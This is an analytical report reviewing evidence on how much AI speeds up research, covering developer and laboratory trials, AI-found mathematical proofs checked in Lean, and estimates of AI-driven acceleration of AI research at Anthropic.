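People who develop a new AI method have reasons to publish their successes and to compare the method with weak alternatives. Manso and colleagues checked for one form of this bias, asking whether papers were more likely to give costs as numbers when AI had performed well. They found no sign of it (p = 0.81). The check covers only what published papers leave out, so it can't detect failed projects that nobody wrote up.

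The search for papers may have added to the problem, because the sample search terms for fluid dynamics and materials science include the word "speedup", which favours papers that advertise one. Papers that gave costs as numbers also had better results for AI, which was worse and costlier in 10.8% of their comparisons, against 19.3% overall. The 614-fold saving is best read as typical of surrogates that worked well enough to publish.

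The cutoff date has the opposite effect, because AI had been gaining on simulation. The share of cases in which AI was both better and cheaper than simulation rose from 22.2% before 2012 to 30.5% in 2016–2019 and 49.5% in 2020–2024. Even in that last period, AI did worse than simulation in 41% of cases. An average over the whole period understates what recent networks can do, and the collection contains nothing from the nearly two years since the cutoff. Against statistical methods, the share of cases in which AI cost more and did no better fell from over 40% before 2016 to about 22% in 2016–2019 and stayed near that level in 2020–2024.

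Replacing a whole method with AI may also be harder than adding AI to part of it. In 79 further comparisons where researchers kept the existing method and added AI to part of it, the result was better and cheaper 69.6% of the time. The sample is small, though, and people probably add AI where they already know it will remove a bottleneck.

### Software developers with and without AI

Scientists still have to choose the problem, prepare the data and interpret the answer, and comparisons between methods leave out this work. Trials with people include more of it, and some of the most careful trials are in software.

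*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed real jobs, such as fixing bugs, in large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR then randomly decided, for each of the 246 jobs, whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers defined each job beforehand, they couldn't appear more productive just by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

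The developers took 19% longer to finish jobs when they could use AI, a speedup of 0.84. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%. This is a strong reason to distrust speedup estimates based only on people's impressions.

METR's trial is much weaker evidence about software work in general. The developers knew their projects very well, and the projects had strict standards, which left less room for AI to help. Earlier experiments had found clear speedups on simpler tasks, such as writing a basic web server. The confidence interval in METR's trial ran from 2% to 39% more time with AI. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, estimates that repeat trials could find anything from 55% less time to 193% more if the effect of AI varied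 between groups of developers as much as effects vary between medical or economic trials.

The trial is also out of date. The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and fewer than half had previously used the AI code editor that METR provided. METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the original trial took 18% less time with AI, a speedup of 1.22. The 47 new developers took 4% less, a speedup of 1.04. Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

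METR considers these figures a likely lower bound, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Including such tasks would have raised the measured speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. The time spent on each task also became harder to measure, because developers worked on other things while an agent was running.

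A trial can compare two AI models so that no one has to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The speedup over working without AI would be larger if Opus 4.6 already helped. The figure comes from one AI research task, where a computer can measure success directly.

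### Novices in a biology laboratory

A trial in a wet lab, which handles living material or chemicals, gave a less favourable result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps untrained people acquire laboratory skills that someone could misuse. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks, from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing human cells. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

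The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other outcomes suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Most of these results are success rates, which can't be converted into speedups.

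AI seems to help novices far more with biology tasks on a computer than with those in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based problems as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The tasks and participants differed from those in the laboratory trial, so comparing the two results doesn't show exactly how much physical work reduces AI's benefit. Still, the contrast fits the theory that AI helps less when people have to work by hand.

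METR's original trial found that AI slowed software work, and the laboratory trial did not find an effect. Both used models that were roughly a year and a half old by the end of 2026, so their results should not be assumed to hold for current AI. In software, newer tools had moved the estimate from a slowdown towards a speedup within a year, and by May 2026 METR (2026) was reporting that agents could finish some software projects that take people days or weeks. The laboratory result may also be out of date, because some of the participants' trouble came from wrong answers that newer models may not give. But participants also struggled with practical skills such as keeping cells free of contamination, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Better reasoning alone may help less with those skills.

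### The missing trial of professional laboratory scientists

Experienced scientists might benefit more from AI than novices do, because they can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions, or less, because they need less help, as may have happened with METR's developers. One paper seemed to settle the question for a while.

MIT, where Toner-Rodgers was based, has disavowed his paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), and its figures should not count as evidence. The paper described a large American company that gave an AI tool for designing materials to teams among its 1,018 scientists in random order. It claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. Many people cited these figures as the first causal evidence of AI's effect on real industrial research.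 The claimed gains shrank between discovery and product, as they would if there were a bottleneck, but this pattern should not count as evidence of one.

The paper appeared to follow professional scientists from an idea to a working product, with a randomly chosen comparison group. METR's study of developers and Hong and colleagues' study of novices can't provide that evidence. Comparisons between methods can't either, because a more accurate prediction of a material's properties does not show how much sooner a laboratory will make a useful material.

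### From a faster task to a faster field

A fair comparison has to hold the task constant, but people who get a faster tool often change what they do. In METR's example, an engineer splits the day's hours equally between writing documents, which take one hour each, and making software changes, which take five hours each. If AI cuts each software change to one hour, the engineer's old mix of work goes 1.67 times faster. If the engineer then makes many more software changes, the new mix goes 3 times faster than it would have without AI. Under METR's assumptions about how useful each kind of work is, the value of a day's work rises by a factor of 2.24.

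All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. A trial that fixes the jobs in advance comes closest to 1.67, while people considering their current work may report a figure nearer 3. For this reason, METR (2026) asked separately about the speed and the value of work in its survey of technical workers.

When AI speeds up coding, the rest of the project may also fail to keep up. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews of new code took longer and more of the code needed revision, so review became the bottleneck. The study was not a randomised trial, but it covers code review, which a trial of coding alone would miss.

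Even a perfect trial can mislead about the speedup of a whole field, because its participants are usually a small part of the field. Suppose 100 plant scientists share a greenhouse with room for 110 crops a year, and each grows one. In a trial, five of them get AI, plan their work faster, and grow two crops each. The greenhouse has room for all 105 crops, so AI doubles these scientists' output in the trial. If all 100 get AI, they will want to grow 200 crops but still have room for only 110, so the field's output will rise by 10%.

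The trial can also underestimate the speedup from AI. If one of the five scientists with AI breeds a bean that survives drought and shares the seed, the 95 without AI can use it too. The whole field then moves faster, but the trial won't detect that gain because both groups share it.

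## Case reports from mathematics and theoretical computer science

Most evidence about AI in research mathematics comes from case reports of individual problems that an AI system solved. These reports cannot be used to estimate an average speedup, but they show what is possible when both the reasoning and the validation run on computers. The problems solved in 2026 included some of the most famous in mathematics.

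### The main proofs of 2026

| Result | Announced | System | Reported time or cost | Method of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six of the ten First Proof problems | February | Aletheia, from Google DeepMind | About a week allowed | Experts read the answers |
| Quantum parallel repetition theorem | By 1 August | An internal version of OpenAI's Astra | Under $2,000 of computing | Lean |
| Unique Games Conjecture and L = BPL | 6 October | An internal OpenAI model | Three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing for the average result in the release | Lean, at least for the Unique Games Conjecture |
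| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | Early November | A research system running an unreleased Anthropic model | Third day of a run | Lean, and experts read the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Anthropic's Claude, guided by a mathematician | Months | Lean, with several independent checkers |

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and of L = BPL. The Unique Games Conjecture concerns problems such as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. No known fast method always finds the best split, so programs use approximations. The conjecture implies that for many such problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation is NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can solve NP-hard problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the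 conjecture for as long as he had known her. L = BPL means that a computer with very little memory can solve no more problems by making random choices than it can without them.

OpenAI published these two proofs among 722 papers on 372 problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The three-hour average comes from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

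The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, now a theorem, implies that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot succeed with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered the search from a simpler setting to a more promising one, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This long collaboration with an expert differed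 from OpenAI's use of single prompts.

In all these announcements, a company or its staff decided which successes to report. Mathematicians designed the First Proof challenge to avoid that. They set ten questions from their own research, with answers they had found but not published. Aletheia solved six, according to most of the experts who read its answers. The organisers fixed the list in advance, so the results include the four failures. With only ten problems, however, six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The challenge did not time people on the same questions, so it measures a success rate but not a speedup. Mathematicians have since run a second round, which The Washington Post describes.

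### How AI writes a proof and Lean checks it

A small theorem shows the process: the sum of two even numbers is even.

1. The model writes the statement in Lean: for any whole numbers *a* and *b*, if both are even, then *a* + *b* is even. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already defines "even", which means that *a* = *r* + *r* for some whole number *r*.
2. The model looks for an argument. Here *a* = *r* + *r* and *b* = *s* + *s*, so *a* + *b* = (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*). For a hard theorem it looks for smaller claims that together imply the result, and may abandon many routes.
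3. The model writes the argument as Lean code and runs it. If a step does not follow, Lean returns an error showing what remains to prove, and the model tries again.
4. When the code compiles, Lean has expanded it into elementary logical steps that go back to the axioms of mathematics, and its checking program, the kernel, has accepted each one.

The order can vary. OpenAI's October results came as ordinary papers, and fewer than half had Lean code, while Alpöge released only Lean code.

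Referees check proofs by reading them, which is why a paper can wait the better part of a year for acceptance. Even the author may not be sure of a long proof. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that Peter Scholze finished writing one in November 2019 and feared he had missed something. A year later he asked whether people could put it into Lean, and they confirmed it in 2021. Translating proofs into Lean used to be the slow part, and AI now does most of it. Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, puts the Lean work at 17 hours for an OpenAI proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. An older estimate was 40 hours for one textbook page, but the comparison is rough because the 17 hours are machine time and the 40 are human labour.

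People still have to check what a Lean proof proves. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. That looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 makes it false. An expert spots this at once. Checking the theorem statement in a recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder, because the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant definitions carefully.

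Some Lean code also proves less than readers may assume. Buzzard's Xena post counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. In the Navier-Stokes case, the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, according to a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). When the two proofs differ, the theorem can still be true, but the Lean check does not show whether the written argument works.

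Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean community used two programs to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof, which guards against bugs in Lean's own kernel, such as the one its developers fixed earlier in the year. Claude wrote one of the checkers, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026), so it matters that other people contributed independent ones.

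Without Lean, checking can take much longer than finding the proof. Harvard (2026) describes a problem in theoretical physics that an internal OpenAI model solved in 12 hours. Four physicists then spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. If the model had answered instantly, the work would have taken 7 days instead of 7.5.

AI can also speed up ordinary refereeing. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which was written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours. However, finding a mistake is easier than showing that there are none, which only a formal check can do.

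### Why famous proofs do not give a field speedup

The October release is unusually informative because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried. The total was about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and OpenAI had results for 372 of them (9.3%). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 234 problems, or 5.9% of those tried. If failed attempts took as much computing as successful ones, each full solution required about 51 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing instead of three, which is still very little.

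The failures matter more for the field, which could have hundreds of very large task speedups and only a small overall one. Suppose all 4,000 problems would take people equally long. Solving 9.3% of them instantly and none of the others would speed up work on the whole list by a factor of only 1.1. The 9.3% figure is a snapshot of one model given little time per problem, and longer efforts do better, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis six weeks later.

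Outsiders could not make even this calculation for earlier announcements. In August, OpenAI presented solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that the company did not give the number of failures. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown confirmed that there were some, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, passed on a rumour that there were about 500 attempts, which would mean a success rate of about 2%.

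The problems are also unusual because someone had already posed them precisely and each has a definite answer. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that AI's greatest successes up to summer 2026 came from questions posed by Paul Erdős, and that mathematicians were asking what makes those questions different from the rest of mathematics. Much mathematical work consists of inventing definitions or finding the right question, and a list of open problems doesn't include that work.

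Even for a single theorem, the speedup depends greatly on the baseline. Quantum parallel repetition, one of the ten August results, is an example. It concerns two players who share entangled quantum particles but cannot communicate, and who play a game they cannot always win. The theorem means that their chance of winning many copies of the game at once shrinks exponentially with the number of copies. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, recalls spending a couple of years on the subject as a graduate student.

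If the AI took three hours, the October average, the speedup is about 29,000-fold compared with ten years without progress (87,600 hours). Compared with two years of one person's work (about 4,000 hours), it is about 1,300-fold, or 22 times smaller.

As a baseline, ten calendar years overstates the human effort, because it includes nights, holidays and long periods when perhaps nobody was working on the problem. It also doesn't show when people would have solved the problem without AI, which could have been next year or never. Yuen's two years understates the effort, because that work produced important partial results but not the full theorem, and other people worked on the problem too.

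Both figures also exclude any human work done after the model finishes. For another AI-assisted proof, about fluids, the human authors spent several weeks reworking the arguments into an acceptable form, according to the mathematician Terence Tao (2026). Adding a month of such work (160 hours) to the three hours of computing would reduce the speedup from 1,300 to about 25.

More ordinary work suggests speedups of about this size. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that early adopters do in a day what would once have taken weeks or months, which implies a speedup of perhaps 10 to 60 times, counted in working days. But these enthusiasts are describing tasks that went well, and METR's first trial showed how unreliable such impressions can be.

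### Understanding, explanation and the choice of questions

On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, ranked first because people can read it. A new Navier-Stokes proof ranked second because it has a clear strategy but still needs a professional write-up. The Riemann proof ranked last. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". At 20 pages a day, one person would need 34 years to read it.

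The customs for accepting a proof also add delay. Huxiu notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute will award its $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis only after a proof has been formally published and open to public scrutiny for at least two years.

AI proofs can be easier to absorb than this. According to Aaronson, experts had read and understood the Aaronson-Ambainis proof by the end of November, within weeks of its announcement. Careless writing can make a proof hard to read, whatever its length. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, but when she asked OpenAI's Astra about a central construction, it pieced together the answer from claims scattered across the paper. A post relayed by theHigherGeometer (2026) describes someone asking Claude for a better-written version of the proof and getting one. Some of the backlog therefore exists because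 OpenAI published before improving the text, and AI could clear part of it. Even with better text, mathematicians need time to learn an idea well enough to use it elsewhere.

Some mathematicians want to reward that work directly. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) argues that proofs were always a stand-in for the real goal, human understanding, and become a worse one once machines can produce them without that understanding. Sanderson proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations". Moshkovitz imagines a good future for people with vision and creative ideas, which AI could help them check and carry out. In both accounts, people would spend less time proving things and more time explaining them or deciding what is worth proving.

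A solution can even slow a field. Days before OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result in September, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well without knowing the answer. Mathematicians valued the problem largely for the methods they expected to develop while solving it, and they have less reason to develop them once the answer is known.

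People can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Mathematicians have always cited results that they had not checked themselves, and a Lean proof makes this safer. Leech and colleagues report that one proof in the October release already relies on two other new results from the same release. That proof shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Four more of the papers cite a new theorem about the zeta function, the function at the centre of the Riemann hypothesis. A proof that relies on other results is only as reliable as the least-checked of them. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean proof.

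The reply is more convincing for some theorems than for others. Computer scientists had spent two decades working out what would follow if the Unique Games Conjecture were true, and all of those consequences became established results once the proof was verified. For Navier-Stokes, where the methods matter more than the answer, a proof that few people understand is much less useful.

The unit distance problem shows how quickly a field can move when people do understand an AI's result. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved his conjectured answer in May 2026, and human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* describes a counterexample to a different conjecture, where people did almost all the work but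 were directly inspired by the AI's disproof.

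## Developers' records from software and AI research

The AI companies behind many of these proofs also record how AI changes their own work. Most of these records count things like lines of code or tasks given to agents, and few measure how quickly the company's models improve. At Anthropic, code per engineer has grown more than 45-fold since 2024, while the best outside estimate is that its models now improve about twice as fast as before.

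### Time horizons

METR gives AI agents tasks that skilled people have also done, and measures each task's difficulty by how long those people took. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also from METR, defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks, double about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

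The 27-hour time horizon measures how long the work takes a person, so it doesn't give the speedup directly. The agent may need far less time or, with long computations, more, and half its attempts fail. Suppose an engineer gives an agent a 27-hour job, the agent works for 3 hours, and the engineer needs 2 hours to check the result. If half the attempts fail and the engineer does the failed jobs by hand, the average job takes 5 + 13.5 = 18.5 hours, a speedup of 1.5. If 90% of attempts succeed and an automatic test replaces the engineer's check, the average falls to 3 + 2.7 = 5.7 hours, a speedup of 4.7.

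Time horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. In January, METR (2026) put them at about the same length in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen. One 2025 model had a horizon of about 2 minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. Work that calls for judgment is also harder for AI. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

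Everyday research inside AI companies is messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those OpenAI and Google recorded on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the estimated length of each horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Equal multiples of task length also do not represent equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time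 horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

### Code and delegated work at Anthropic

*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports two figures from Anthropic's October securities filing. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Neither figure is a comparison of the same job with and without AI, or a measure of whether the extra code was worth writing.

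Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, argues that a large enough rise in code still implies a large speedup. Kwa uses an earlier figure from Anthropic, whose staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needed code and other work in a fixed ratio, instantaneous coding would let them spend all their time on the other work. They would then finish twice as many projects and need only twice as much code. The 8-fold rise means the ratio can't be fixed, and Kwa finds, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output.

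If we assume that coding took half of researchers' time and that they now divide their time optimally, the CES function implies that 8 times as much code gives about 2.8 times the output, whether σ is 0.5 or 1. With 45 times as much code, output is 3.7 times as high if σ is 0.5 and 6.7 times as high if σ is 1.

All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but agents may write more lines to do the same job. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion. One reply to Kwa suggests that teams may try more product ideas because code is easier to produce, yet find good ones only about as often as before.

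A third figure, which covers research more broadly, comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). It reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Anthropic based this estimate on its own models' ratings of who led each piece of work, so it depends on how accurate those ratings are. Converting the share into a speedup requires further assumptions. If people would otherwise have done that 26% themselves, and it now takes them no time, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Claude saves people less time if it mostly does extra work that nobody would have done otherwise.

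Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The experiment compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. People may choose unusually badly at such moments, so the result doesn't show that Claude would do as well across a whole project.

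### The verification of 123 software libraries

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property for every possible input, whereas ordinary tests try only some inputs. It has usually taken experts years. The best-known example, the operating system core seL4, took 20 person-years to verify. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic describes the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs first, because nobody can prove that faulty code is safe.

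The seL4 proof's 20 person-years are a poor basis for estimating the work in Anthropic's 123 verifications (2,460 person-years at that rate) because the jobs are so different. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel's code does what a detailed specification requires. Anthropic's proofs cover narrower properties. One of them, for a library for RISC-V computer chips, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The library could still calculate wrong answers, or fail on larger inputs or in multithreaded programs. Part of seL4's 20 person-years also went into developing methods and proof tools that later projects could reuse.

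Measuring the speedup would require specialists to prove the same properties of the same libraries with current tools. The project is better evidence of a gain in throughput, because most of these libraries would probably have gone without proofs otherwise. Few open-source projects can pay for years of expert work.

### Estimates of Anthropic's overall speedup

Anthropic has also estimated its overall research speedup. Its August risk report describes AI research at the company as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). In a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR read that version and calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

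The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses it when progress is at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

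The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. Over eleven weeks, METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The table compares the rate of progress since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

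| Basis of the estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Those scores under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores of all developers' models | 1.4 times |

These figures compare two periods, so they aren't speedups in the strict sense of research with AI against research without it. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress went from 1 to 2, AI's part would be a rise from 1 to about 1.8. If it went only from 1 to 1.4, AI's part would be a rise to about 1.3. AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period, however, so the speedup over having no AI at all could be larger. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that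 METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. (Compute is the usual word for the processing power that AI runs on.)

Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, and the newest models already score near the top of many benchmarks. These estimates still come much closer to capturing a field's speedup than any count of code does, because they measure how good the finished models are.

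### Training runs, experiments and compute

Progress may have grown far less than the amount of code because much of the code adds little. AI research also has slow steps that more code does not remove. To test an idea, researchers usually have to train a model, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Chan and colleagues identify full training runs, which can take three months or more, as the most significant slow step.

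Suppose a new model takes three months of research followed by three months of training. If AI makes the research 10 times faster, the total falls from 6 months to 3.3, a speedup of about 1.8. Even if the research took no time, the speedup would be only 2. Developers can avoid part of the wait by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, and more efficient methods shorten the training itself, but nobody knows how much time either can save.

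Experiments also use chips that are needed for other work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the compute used to train new models, to run experiments, and to run the AI agents doing research. If a company has a fixed number of chips, running more agents leaves fewer chips for testing the agents' ideas. Adding chips lets the company run more experiments, but it helps less where each experiment depends on the last.

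### Can research labour replace compute?

How much this matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. A company that can easily replace one input with another should buy much more of whichever becomes relatively cheap. They therefore fitted this equation:

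ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2% more compute per person, σ is 2.

The estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the largest current models instead of raw compute, and σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

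The two versions disagree because compute became much cheaper while the models became much larger. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. In the first version, they spent more of their budgets on compute as it became cheaper, as they would if it could replace staff. In the second version, the price of one full-sized experiment rose faster than wages, and companies that still spent a growing share on compute probably couldn't do without it.

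Each version has a serious weakness. Adding the size of the largest models to the equation changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if the first version were correct. The first estimate also falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently, and a value below 1 means that compute limits progress. The second version stays near or below zero in all their checks, but every check relies on weak data about experiments. Companies don't publish their research compute, so the main estimates assume that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-sized experiments the same for every company in every year.

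Both versions use only 27 yearly observations and assume that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025. METR's study provides newer evidence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that roughly doubling the speed of progress through extra labour, without running short of compute, rules out the strongest bottleneck views. The CES function partly supports this. With equal weights on labour and experiments, a 1.8-fold increase due to AI would be impossible at a σ of 0.3, where the ceiling is 1.35, and would use up most of the possible gain at 0.5, where the ceiling is 2. But the lower estimate of 1.3 fits either value. Davidson adds that compute could still become the bottleneck later, and considers this the most plausible form of the bottleneck argument.

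### Whether Amdahl's law caps automated AI research

The dispute matters most if AI comes to do all the reasoning in AI research. If Amdahl's law applies, the speedup would then approach a limit set by the experiments. In the small training jobs that Peng and colleagues timed, that limit was between 1.05 and 2.9 times.

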